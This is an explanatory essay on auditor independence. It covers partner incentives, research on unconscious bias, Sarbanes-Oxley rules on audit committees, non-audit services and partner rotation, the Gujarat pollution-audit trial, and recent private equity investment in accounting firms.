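An auditor's reputation can also attract the wrong clients, because executives choose auditors too, and some may prefer a lenient one. Research described by the Mendoza College of Business at Notre Dame found that an auditor's clients tend to resemble one another in misconduct unrelated to the audit, and that some auditors avoid clients who could damage their reputation. If careful firms turn doubtful companies away, those companies will end up with less careful auditors.

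Andersen's fate supports half of Easterbrook's argument. The firm lost almost everything, far more than any client could have paid it, but the risk of such a loss did not stop its partners from approving Enron's accounts.

### Why a partner may calculate differently from the firm

The people who make an audit firm's decisions have different stakes in each client. The partner in charge of a large client may depend on it for most of his income, while his colleagues would lose little if it left.

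Suppose the firm in the example has 1,000 partners who share its profits and losses equally, but pays the lead partner extra for managing this client. If the client leaves, he loses $600,000 a year for ten years, which is worth about $3.7 million today. If someone exposes the misleading accounts, his share of the firm's $1 billion loss is $1 million. He also expects to lose $5 million in fines and future earnings, for a total of $6 million. Refusing therefore leaves him better off financially only if the chance of exposure is above 61 per cent.

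Each of the lead partner's colleagues would lose about $64,000 if the client left and $1 million if the firm were caught, so they would want him to reject the accounts if the chance of being caught were above 6.4 per cent. Between 6.4 and 61 per cent, he would gain by approving accounts that they would want him to reject.

Actual audits do not fit this simple picture well. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two earlier studies in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to the local office. The offices may have seen their biggest clients as their biggest legal risks. But these results are averages for whole offices, so they provide little evidence about how a single partner behaves under pressure in an unusual case.

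A firm can reduce the problem by tying partners' pay to the results of the whole firm and by letting specialists elsewhere in the firm overrule them. Andersen had such specialists, but it took one of them, Carl Bass, off Enron matters at Enron's request.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

The calculations above assume that auditors know when they are giving in to pressure. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues argued that most do not. In a process they called "moral seduction," small pressures accumulate over the years, and professionals slant their conclusions while sincerely believing that they are being fair. If so, even a partner's sincere assurance that fees never influenced him is weak evidence that they didn't.

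Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the idea on working auditors in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. For the first of three experiments, they recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read the same five invented cases, which raised questions that the accounting rules did not clearly answer, such as when to record revenue and how to treat research costs. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

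Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. When asked for the correct figures, the first group also gave answers somewhat more favourable to the company, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The setting probably made the auditors more careful than usual. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of the auditors had recently joined the firm from Andersen, after its conviction. No real client was watching, and no fee depended on their answers. But the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from auditors being extra strict on behalf of the investor, and the results don't show which group was closer to the right answer.

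The second experiment tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to do so. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents gave public advice on its value and then gave the researchers a private estimate, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if the private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

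The agents' private estimates still leaned towards the side they had represented. If they had been exaggerating on purpose, they should have corrected themselves in private to earn the bonus. In a third experiment, which varied how close agents were to their clients, acting as an advocate also biased later attempts at impartial judgement. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased figures. But $3 is a small reward, and none of the participants had an auditor's training or legal duties.

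Penalties would do little about this kind of bias, because they deter only people who know they are doing wrong. In a 2002 article that Management And Accounting Web summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not address the problem. They expected stricter accounting standards to help little, because even slight ambiguity is enough to bias judgements. They also thought that disclosing a conflict of interest could make the auditor's bias worse. If they are right, the remedy is to stop the auditor from depending on the client.

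### What Congress chose in 2002

Congress still let companies pay their auditors, but Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the power to hire and dismiss auditors to the board's audit committee. The committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. Its members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and it must have a procedure for receiving anonymous complaints from employees. Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply.

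Section 303 forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor to make the accounts materially misleading. When the SEC adopted rules under this section in 2003, its examples of improper influence included trying to have a partner removed from an audit for objecting to the company's accounting, much as Enron had done with Bass.

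In the worked example, the auditor still has $64 million at stake under section 301 but is less likely to lose it by reporting honestly. If the committee protected the auditor half the time, refusing would be worthwhile at a 3.2 per cent chance of exposure instead of 6.4 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on whether the committee really makes the decision, and Enron's audit committee had seldom questioned what it was told.

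Studies since 2002 suggest that audit committees have become stronger without displacing management. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed audit partners and managers, who said that committees were much more active and knowledgeable than before the Act, but that management still strongly influenced which auditor a company appointed or dismissed. Beck and Mauldin (2014) studied audit fees during the recession that began in 2007, when companies were trying to cut costs. Fees fell more at companies with a powerful chief financial officer than at those with a powerful audit committee, which suggests that in some companies the chief financial officer still did much of the bargaining.

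Personal ties also matter. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) found that companies whose audit committee members knew the chief executive through clubs, charities and similar circles bought less auditing and showed more signs of managed earnings. Such ties do not necessarily disqualify a director under the legal definition of independence, which mostly concerns money and employment.

These studies compare companies that differ in other ways, so they cannot prove that a weak committee causes a weak audit. They do suggest that a committee is probably not in charge if the finance chief negotiates the audit fee, if members rarely meet the auditor without executives present, or if they approve management's choice of auditor without considering another.

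Even a diligent committee depends on management for most of its information about the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers to Corporate Fraud* finds that many safeguards have limited effect against "control fraud", in which top managers direct or assist the deception. Improper practices can then become normal throughout a company, and directors, auditors and even regulators can find it easier to go along than to object. In a 2006 article, Moore and colleagues argued that the Act's changes to auditor independence concerned appearance more than fact.

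### Other ways to appoint and pay

Several proposals would take the choice of auditor away from the company. A stock exchange could appoint auditors for the companies it lists and recover the cost through listing fees. A government agency could appoint them, or do the audits itself, as Senator Barkley suggested in 1933. Either body could assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a common pool. An auditor would then have nothing to lose by reporting honestly on a particular company, although it would still want to please whoever ran the list. Companies would lose the chance to pick a firm that knows their industry.

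From 1983 to 2015 a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed the auditors of English local councils and set their fees. A similar scheme followed, and in 2020 an official review by Tony Redmond found that its fees were at least 25 per cent below what the work required. Taking the choice of auditor away from the audited body does not protect an audit if the new buyer pays too little.

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in 2002 that insurers should hire the auditors. Under his plan, known as financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover against the losses that misleading accounts cause its investors:

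1. An insurer reviews the company and offers a maximum amount of cover at a certain premium.
2. Shareholders vote on how much cover to buy, and the company publishes the amount and the premium.
3. The insurer chooses and pays an auditor.
4. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the cover takes effect, and the insurer pays investors' valid claims.

An insurer that must pay for losses from false accounts wants an auditor who will find them. Investors could also treat a high published premium as a warning, since insurers would charge more to cover a company with doubtful accounts. The same reasoning could apply to insurers or pools that paid for audits of AI models.

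The plan has weaknesses. After a company collapsed, the insurer would have reason to dispute claims and might press the auditor for evidence against them. The losses from a fraud as large as Enron's could also exceed any cover an insurer would sell. An insurer cares about errors that lead to claims, which are not always the errors that matter most to investors. Ronen's plan is still a proposal, so neither its benefits nor these objections have been tested.

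### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on changing who appoints and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

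The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements for the lower fee.

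The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
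- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, when only 19 per cent were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

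The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and auditors' understatement of pollution by about 70 per cent. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put 39 per cent of the reformed plants just under the particulates limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the others, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed plants. The within-firm comparison is less certain for the smaller set of readings that the colleges checked, where the improvement was similar in size but not statistically significant.

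The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues found a likely reason in the regulator's records. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

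The trial cannot show which reform caused the improvement. The sample was too small to test the reforms separately, so every reformed plant had a randomly assigned auditor, payment from the pool, the higher fee and the repeat measurements. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants rose sharply just when it began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which is tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped.

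Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the money and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, checks would do little, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would also fail if the fee did not cover the work. This reasoning is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. A country that copied only the central pool could not count on the same improvement.

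The reform would be harder to apply to company audits than to pollution audits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again within days, but many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. Checkers would often have to judge whether the auditor's reasoning was sound, which brings back some of the ambiguity that allows bias. A financial auditor also has to learn a company's books, so the researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They measured results for only two years and warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

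### Credit ratings

Like an audited company, a company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the credit rating agency that assesses how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But investors who pay for ratings have their own interests, and a rating that only subscribers can see does not help everyone else.

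After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, so that issuers could no longer shop for a favourable rating. In the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not set up the board, and most issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

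## Limiting what else the auditor may sell to the client

An audit committee can protect the audit fee from the company's managers, but the audit firm may also hope to win consulting contracts from them. Whoever sets up an audit therefore has to decide what else the auditor may sell to the client.

### Two dangers and one defence

The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, the release that explained its rule of 2000, describes two dangers in non-audit services.

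One problem with selling other services to an audit client is that the auditor depends more on the client's money. In the worked example, the client pays $52 million a year. If $27 million of that is for consulting, a ban on consulting would cut the client's value to the firm from $63.9 million to about $30.7 million at the same profit margin. The firm would then do better to refuse misleading accounts whenever the chance of exposure was above 3.1 per cent, instead of 6.4 per cent.

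Consulting also gives managers a way to put pressure on the auditor without attracting attention. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to report the change, and investors may ask why, but outsiders are unlikely to notice if it gives its next consulting contract to another firm. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), encouraged firms to use audits to win such contracts, in a guide called "Make Audits Pay: Leveraging the Audit Into Consulting Services".

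The other danger is self-review, and it exists even when the fee is small. An auditor who valued an important asset in June is less likely to question that value in December. An auditor who helped negotiate the finance chief's contract may be slow to raise doubts about the finance chief with the audit committee.

These dangers need different rules. Under a limit on total fees alone, an auditor could still value an asset for a small fee and then audit its own valuation. A ban on valuations would prevent that, but the firm could still earn large fees by selling the client marketing advice.

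The firms argued that consulting improves audits. A team that has reorganised a client's warehouses knows where stock tends to go missing, and a firm that employs computer and tax specialists can call on them when an audit becomes difficult. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the profession's own oversight board had set up at the SEC's request, found some support for this argument. It judged that non-audit work had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the cases where the client bought it.

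The SEC replied that firms could learn the same skills from companies they did not audit. It also doubted that consultants passed on much of what they learned to auditors, since a lawyer for Andersen Consulting had testified that hardly any staff moved between consulting and auditing. Almost three-quarters of the listed companies that the five largest firms audited had bought no management consulting from them in 1999, yet the SEC saw no sign that these companies' audits were inadequate. But a company that needs no consultants may also be easier to audit, which weakens this last argument.

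### The fight over the SEC's 2000 rule

By then the firms had a great deal to lose. The largest firms earned 13 per cent of their revenue from consulting and similar services in 1981 and about half in 1999, when the total in the United States was more than $15 billion. Most of this came from companies they did not audit. Consulting for their own listed audit clients provided about 10 per cent of revenue, but it was growing fast.

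The profession's reputation had also suffered. In January 2000 the SEC published a report on more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to CFO magazine. Most of the breaches involved accountants' investments in clients, not consulting.

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, took his plans to the heads of the five largest firms that spring. He recalled in a television interview, Frontline's *Arthur Levitt* (2002), that Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers offered to cooperate. Ernst & Young had just sold its consulting business, and PricewaterhouseCoopers planned to sell parts of its own. KPMG, Deloitte & Touche and Andersen told him they would fight him in Congress and the courts.

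The proposal covered about nine kinds of service. The SEC or the profession already restricted most of them, so the dispute centred on two others: designing financial information systems for audit clients and taking over their internal audits.

According to Levitt, the opponents hired seven lobbying firms. Frontline reports that Harvey Pitt, who later succeeded him as SEC chairman, represented the profession. In an April letter, which Frontline has published, three leading members of the House Commerce Committee sent Levitt a long list of questions and warned of possible hearings. Levitt said members of Congress later told him that the SEC might lose its funding if it went ahead with the rule. Others wanted to delay it for six months, by which time he would have left office.

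The opponents mainly argued that nobody had shown that consulting damaged audits. The head of one accounting firm suggested waiting until there had been "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash". The SEC answered that its job was to prevent such disasters. It argued that auditors rarely admit to bias, and that demanding proof that each loss of independence leads to a failed audit is like demanding proof that every breach of a fire code leads to a fire.

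Levitt's critics also accused him of unfair tactics. Palmrose and Saul, in *The Push for Auditor Independence* (2001), called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. Both had served on the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, and Palmrose held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers. Members of the panel believed that Levitt and his staff had used the press to discredit its finding that there was little evidence of a problem.

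The two sides settled in November 2000. Representative Michael Oxley, whose name the 2002 Act would bear, suggested a compromise in a letter of 2 November, according to an archive list from the SEC Historical Society. Under the settlement, auditors could still design financial systems for their clients if management took responsibility for the systems, and they could do a limited amount of internal audit work. In return, companies had to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit, for financial systems and for everything else. The SEC had required a similar disclosure until it withdrew the requirement in 1982, according to Economists Incorporated's *Auditor Independence*. Levitt said in 2002 that he would no longer accept the deal.

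### What the fee disclosures revealed

The first figures on what companies paid their auditors for other services appeared in early 2001. The Wall Street Journal examined 307 of the S&P 500 companies and found that the auditors' fees for other services averaged nearly three times their audit fees. Motorola paid KPMG $3.9 million for its audit and $62.3 million for other services. Among listed companies more generally, about half of auditors' fees were for non-audit services.

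The SEC's earlier data had shown that only 4.6 per cent of the largest firms' listed clients paid more for consulting than for the audit in 1999. But that figure left out tax work and much other work that companies now had to count, and it gave a small company the same weight as Motorola.

Non-audit work made up about 52 per cent of what Enron paid Andersen, close to the average and well below the share at many large companies. An investor who searched the new disclosures for a suspiciously high share would probably have passed over Enron. The total bill and the nature of the work were better warnings, but the disclosures did not describe the work.

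### What sections 201 and 202 changed

After Enron's collapse, Congress banned both of the services that Levitt had given up in the compromise. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists the services that an audit firm may not provide to an issuer while auditing it, and lets the PCAOB add to the list. The SEC filled in the details in 2003. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* gives examples on both sides of the line:

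| Barred for an audit client | Related work that remains lawful |
|---|---|
| Keeping the books or preparing the accounts | Only work whose results the audit will not cover |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | Assessing a system's controls and recommending improvements |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | Valuations used only for tax |
| Actuarial calculation of amounts in the accounts | Explaining the methods and assumptions |
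| Internal audit of accounting controls and financial systems | Internal audit of operations unrelated to the accounts |
| Acting as a manager, or recruiting managers | Recommending better internal controls |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | None |
| Legal services, and expert work to support the client in a dispute | Investigating a suspected accounting error for the audit committee |

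The list of banned services is based on the SEC's existing principles that an auditor should not audit its own work, advocate for the client or act as the client's management. None of these principles limits how much a client may pay its auditor for services that are still legal.

Section 202 leaves that judgement to the audit committee, which must approve every lawful service in advance. The committee may delegate approval to one or more of its independent members, or adopt a policy that covers particular services in detail, but it may not hand the decision to management. Services that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the time are exempt from advance approval if they amount to no more than 5 per cent of the year's payments to the auditor and the committee approves them before the audit ends. Companies must also publish the auditor's fees, now in four groups: audit, audit-related, tax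 and all other.

The SEC added a rule that Congress had not asked for. A firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling non-audit services to that partner's own audit client.

Tax work is the largest exception. An auditor may prepare a client's tax returns and advise it on how to pay less tax, as long as the audit committee approves. The SEC allowed this on the grounds that accounting firms had always done such work, tax law is detailed, and the tax authorities can check any return. But the tax charge is a figure in the accounts, so an auditor who gives tax advice may later have to judge the effects of that advice.

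The SEC barred auditors from representing audit clients in tax court and told audit committees to be wary of tax-avoidance schemes that the auditor had recommended. In 2005 the PCAOB also barred auditors from charging audit clients contingent fees, selling them aggressive tax shelters, or doing personal tax work for executives who oversee the accounts.

### A stock-control system under the rules

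Suppose a listed retailer asks its auditor to build a computer system that tracks its stock.

1. *Is the retailer an audit client?* If not, the firm may build whatever the retailer wants. Here it is.
2. *Will the system feed the accounts?* Unsold stock is one of the largest figures on a retailer's balance sheet, and the auditor will have to test it. Section 201 therefore bars the work. A low price makes no difference, and the audit committee cannot give permission.
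3. *May the auditor help in some other way?* The retailer hires a software company, which asks the auditor about controls. The auditor may recommend that two employees approve every write-off of missing goods. It may not write the program or make the decision for management.
4. *What if the system has nothing to do with the accounts?* The retailer also wants software to plan its delivery routes. The auditor may build this if the audit committee approves it first, and the retailer must include the fee in its disclosures.

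Under the 2000 rule, the auditor could also have built the stock system if management accepted responsibility for it in writing and made the important decisions. The auditor would still have had to test figures produced by its own software.

In 2019 the SEC found that PricewaterhouseCoopers had broken these rules by helping to design and install software for a client's financial reporting. It also found that the firm had failed to explain non-audit work properly to audit committees at 15 companies. Advance approval gives little protection if the committee does not know what it is approving. The firm paid about $7.9 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

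### What studies of non-audit fees found

The disclosures of 2001 let researchers test whether clients that bought more consulting had worse audits. The researchers could not observe an auditor giving in to a client, so each team chose an indirect sign of it.

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) looked for signs that managers had adjusted profits, mainly by measuring discretionary accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company records at a different time from the cash they relate to, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Researchers predict a company's accruals from its sales and assets. They call the difference between the reported and predicted amounts discretionary, and treat it as possible manipulation. If a company is predicted to have $10 million of accruals but reports $14 million, its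 discretionary accruals are $4 million.

In a sample of about 3,000 companies, those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to report profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Companies that paid higher audit fees tended to show the opposite pattern. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, which suggests some investors were worried.

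Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew challenged this result in 2003, using a similar sample of about 3,000 companies. They adjusted each company's expected accruals for its financial performance and separated accruals that raised profits from those that lowered them. The link with non-audit fees remained only for accruals that lowered profits, which one would not expect if auditors were letting managers exaggerate profits. They also found no reliable link between non-audit fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

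DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied whether auditors warn that a company may not stay in business, a decision that belongs to the auditor alone. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, they found no significant link between non-audit fees and the chance of a warning. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations outweighed what they could gain by giving in to clients.

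Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. A version of the research covered 382 restating companies and 443 others, according to the news report *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*. Audit firms supplied the fee data, which covered 1995 to 2000 and separated fees by type of service. Companies that bought financial systems or internal audit work from their auditors were no more likely to restate, and those that bought tax services were less likely to. Restatements had some link to a miscellaneous group of other services.

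### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Discretionary accruals can reflect a badly fitting prediction as easily as manipulation, and a company that is growing or merging may have unusual accruals and also need consultants. Warnings that a company may not survive are clearer, but they concern only companies in trouble. An auditor has little reason to protect future fees from a client that may soon be unable to pay them, and good reason to fear a lawsuit if the client fails without a warning.

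Restatements are stronger evidence that the original accounts were wrong, but they happen only if someone finds the error and makes the company correct it. If consulting made auditors less likely to expose errors, some errors might never have led to a restatement.

Clients also choose how much consulting to buy. If chaotic companies hire more consultants and also make more accounting mistakes, consulting will appear to damage audits even if it has no effect. Similarly, Kinney and colleagues' result on tax does not show that tax advice prevented errors, because well-run companies may buy more of it. Researchers can adjust for size, growth and debt, but they cannot measure everything that leads a company to hire its auditor as a consultant.

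Later research has not settled the matter. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, used groups of companies to reduce measurement error and found that, around the time of the Act, higher non-audit fees were associated with fewer warnings that a company might not survive. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer such warnings but also made fewer mistakes about which companies needed one, a result that both regulators and the profession could cite.

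On balance, consulting does not seem to have done large, measurable harm to the average audit. These studies are much less able to detect a rare disaster, such as an auditor that gives in to one very large client.

### Romano's critique and the replies

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, used this research to attack the Act in *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005). She reviewed 25 studies of non-audit services and found that 19 gave no support for a ban. In her view, Congress had revived an old proposal during a panic and substituted its own judgement for that of directors and shareholders. She wanted companies to be free to opt out of section 201, and Congress to review emergency laws after a set period.

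Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando developed the argument, contending that the ban added nothing because publishing the fees had already achieved whatever could be gained. In *Dodd-Frank*, Bainbridge (2011) endorsed Romano's critique and applied it to the financial reforms of 2010.

In 2007, Robert Prentice and David Spence replied to Romano, disputing the claims that Congress had acted in harmful haste and that the research did not support the Act's main provisions. The history of section 201 supports their argument about haste, since the SEC had held four days of hearings and received almost 3,000 letters on the subject two years before the Act passed.

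The SEC's arguments from 2000 also counter part of her case. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, had told the Commission that in most of his cases it was impossible to tell whether money had influenced the auditor's opinion. The SEC also meant the rules to protect investors' confidence. In a British survey that year, 94 per cent of the analysts who gave an opinion thought large non-audit fees were likely to compromise an audit. But a survey for the AICPA found that 91 per cent of American investors considered audited accounts credible.

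Romano's evidence is strongest against the idea that high consulting fees usually corrupt an audit. It is less informative about self-review, because most of the studies used total fees, which do not separate payment for a marketing plan from payment for a valuation that the auditor must later check. Kinney and colleagues did separate the services and found no harm from the two that Levitt most wanted to ban. The case for banning those two therefore rests more on principle than on data.

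Section 201 would have ended Andersen's internal audit work at Enron, but its list of prohibited services does not include advice on how to account for a planned transaction, which Andersen also gave Enron.

### Fee caps and separate businesses

The European Union limits both the kind and the amount of other work an auditor may sell to a client. Since 2016, its rules have barred auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from selling them a list of services that includes much tax work, although member states may allow some of it. Fees for permitted services may not exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Under that cap, if Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, Andersen could have earned at most $17.5 million from other work, instead of $27 million. A cap is easy to check, but a firm can raise it by charging more for the audit. The 70 per cent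 figure is also a political choice that no study supports.

Britain has tried to separate auditing from the other businesses inside each firm. The construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018 after receiving clean audit opinions. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, then asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately by June 2024. Each audit practice has its own board with a majority of independent members, and publishes its own results. Audit partners' pay must depend on the audit practice's profits, and consulting may not persistently subsidise the audit practice. An audit partner therefore gains little from a colleague's consulting contract. But the firm remains a single partnership, and its leaders still care about total profits.

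The strictest limit would be to split auditing and consulting into separate firms. In September 2022, EY (formerly Ernst & Young) announced a plan to turn most of its consulting business into a separate listed company. Consulting partners would have received shares, and audit partners would have received cash. The plan failed in April 2023 after leaders of the American firm objected, largely because the two sides could not agree on who would keep the tax specialists. Auditors need these specialists to check a client's tax charge, but the specialists also sell profitable advice.

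Even a split between auditing and consulting may not last. Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers gave up most of their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, and all three later built new ones. A regulator that wants a permanent separation would have to forbid audit firms from returning to consulting.

### Violations and private equity, up to 2026

Audit firms have continued to break the rules on services. In 2014 KPMG paid $8.2 million to settle SEC findings that it had provided bookkeeping and other barred services to affiliates of companies it audited. A firm may not realise that a consulting customer belongs to the same group as an audit client, so it needs an accurate list of every client's affiliates.

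The SEC relaxed the rule on affiliates in 2020. Previously, an auditor of one company in a private equity fund's portfolio could lose its independence by consulting for any other company that the fund controlled. Now the auditor loses its independence only if both companies are material to the fund, or if the relationship would cause a reasonable investor to doubt the auditor's impartiality.

Private equity funds have since begun to buy into accounting firms. State laws require accountants to control a firm that performs audits, so the firm usually splits in two. Its partners keep the audit practice, while the fund buys into a second company that owns the tax and consulting business and supplies the audit practice with staff and offices. The SEC described similar arrangements in 2000, when the buyers were financial services companies. EisnerAmper made the first major private equity deal in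 2021, and larger firms such as Grant Thornton and Baker Tilly followed in 2024. Cohn reported in *Firms balance independence vs. private equity funding* (2026) that funds were still investing heavily in the sector in July 2026.

This creates new forms of both dangers the SEC described in 2000. The audit practice depends on a company whose owners want fast growth, and that company has reason to prefer clients who buy consulting. The auditor may also have ties to the many other businesses the fund owns, and would normally have to stop auditing those the fund controls.

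Debt can add to the pressure for profits. In August 2026 Baker Tilly dropped plans to borrow about $3 billion, which it would have used partly to refinance earlier debt and partly to pay a dividend, according to Accounting Today's *Baker Tilly calls off $3B debt deal* (2026). It is too early to tell whether private equity ownership has made audits worse.

*AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the AICPA was still considering at the end of August how its independence rules should treat these owners. Meanwhile, audit firms were lobbying over the SEC's plans to ease other post-Enron rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Firms that had fought the SEC's limits on consulting in 2000 now had a financial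 interest in keeping some of the rules that followed.

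## Limiting how long the same auditor stays

Long tenure can make an audit partner go easy on a client even if he doesn't hope to sell it other services. He may trust managers he has worked with for years too readily, and if he finds an error in an old figure, he has to admit that he approved it. Andersen was exposed to both problems at Enron. It had audited the company since it was formed in 1985, and several former Andersen employees worked there.

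A new auditor has no past opinions to defend but knows less about the company. Suppose a manufacturer has valued its spare parts the same way for eight years. A new partner may ask why, which the previous partner stopped doing long ago. But the previous partner may remember which warehouse holds parts that will never sell.

In DeAngelo's terms, the two effects can cancel out. Experienced auditors might discover 80 per cent of serious errors and report 60 per cent of those they discover, while newcomers discover 60 per cent and report 80 per cent. Either way, investors hear about 48 per cent of the errors.

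### Partner rotation under section 203

American accountants have rotated partners since the 1970s under their profession's own rules. By 2002 those rules let a lead partner stay for seven years and return after two. They did not limit the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work.

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shortened the period and covered both partners. An audit firm may not audit an issuer if its lead or concurring partner has performed audit services for that issuer in each of the five previous fiscal years. The firm itself may stay indefinitely. Congress did not say how long the partners must stay away, so the SEC decided that in 2003 and added limits for other partners:

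| Partner | Maximum consecutive years | Years off |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | 5 | 5 |
| Concurring partner | 5 | 5 |
| Other partners who make significant decisions on the audit or deal regularly with the parent company's management and audit committee | 7 | 2 |
| Lead partner for a subsidiary with at least 20% of the group's assets or revenue | 7 | 2 |
| Specialists, such as tax partners, and technical experts in the firm's national office | No limit | None |

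The SEC had first proposed that most of the partners on an audit leave it after five years and stay off it for another five. PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that for one multinational client it would have to rotate 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rule also exempts firms with fewer than five issuer clients and fewer than ten partners, provided the PCAOB reviews their audit of each of those clients at least once every three years.

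*Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, guidance from the SEC's staff, closes some loopholes. Years as lead and concurring partner count together, so someone who reviews an audit for two years may then lead it for only three. The count does not restart when a partner moves to another firm and takes the client along. A year spent advising the company on tax does not count as time off.

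The international code is looser and allows a lead partner to serve for seven years before a five-year break, as IESBA's *Long Association Staff QA* (2017) explains.

### One audit team over ten years

Suppose an audit firm has a listed client with one large subsidiary. Adams becomes lead partner in year 1. Baker, the concurring partner, has already served for two years, so the firm will not lose both of them at once. Evans leads the audit of the subsidiary. The firm could then staff the audit like this:

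| Year | Lead partner | Concurring partner | Other partner at the parent | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Adams | Baker | None | Evans |
| 4–5 | Adams | Dunn | Cole | Evans |
| 6–7 | Cole | Dunn | None | Evans |
| 8 | Cole | Dunn | None | Ford |
| 9 | Cole | Baker | None | Ford |
| 10 | Cole | Baker | None | Evans |

Cole joins two years early to learn the business and then leads the audit for five years, reaching the seven-year maximum for any audit partner. Baker leaves after year 3, stays away for five years and returns in year 9. Evans needs only two years off. A tax partner could work on the audit throughout.

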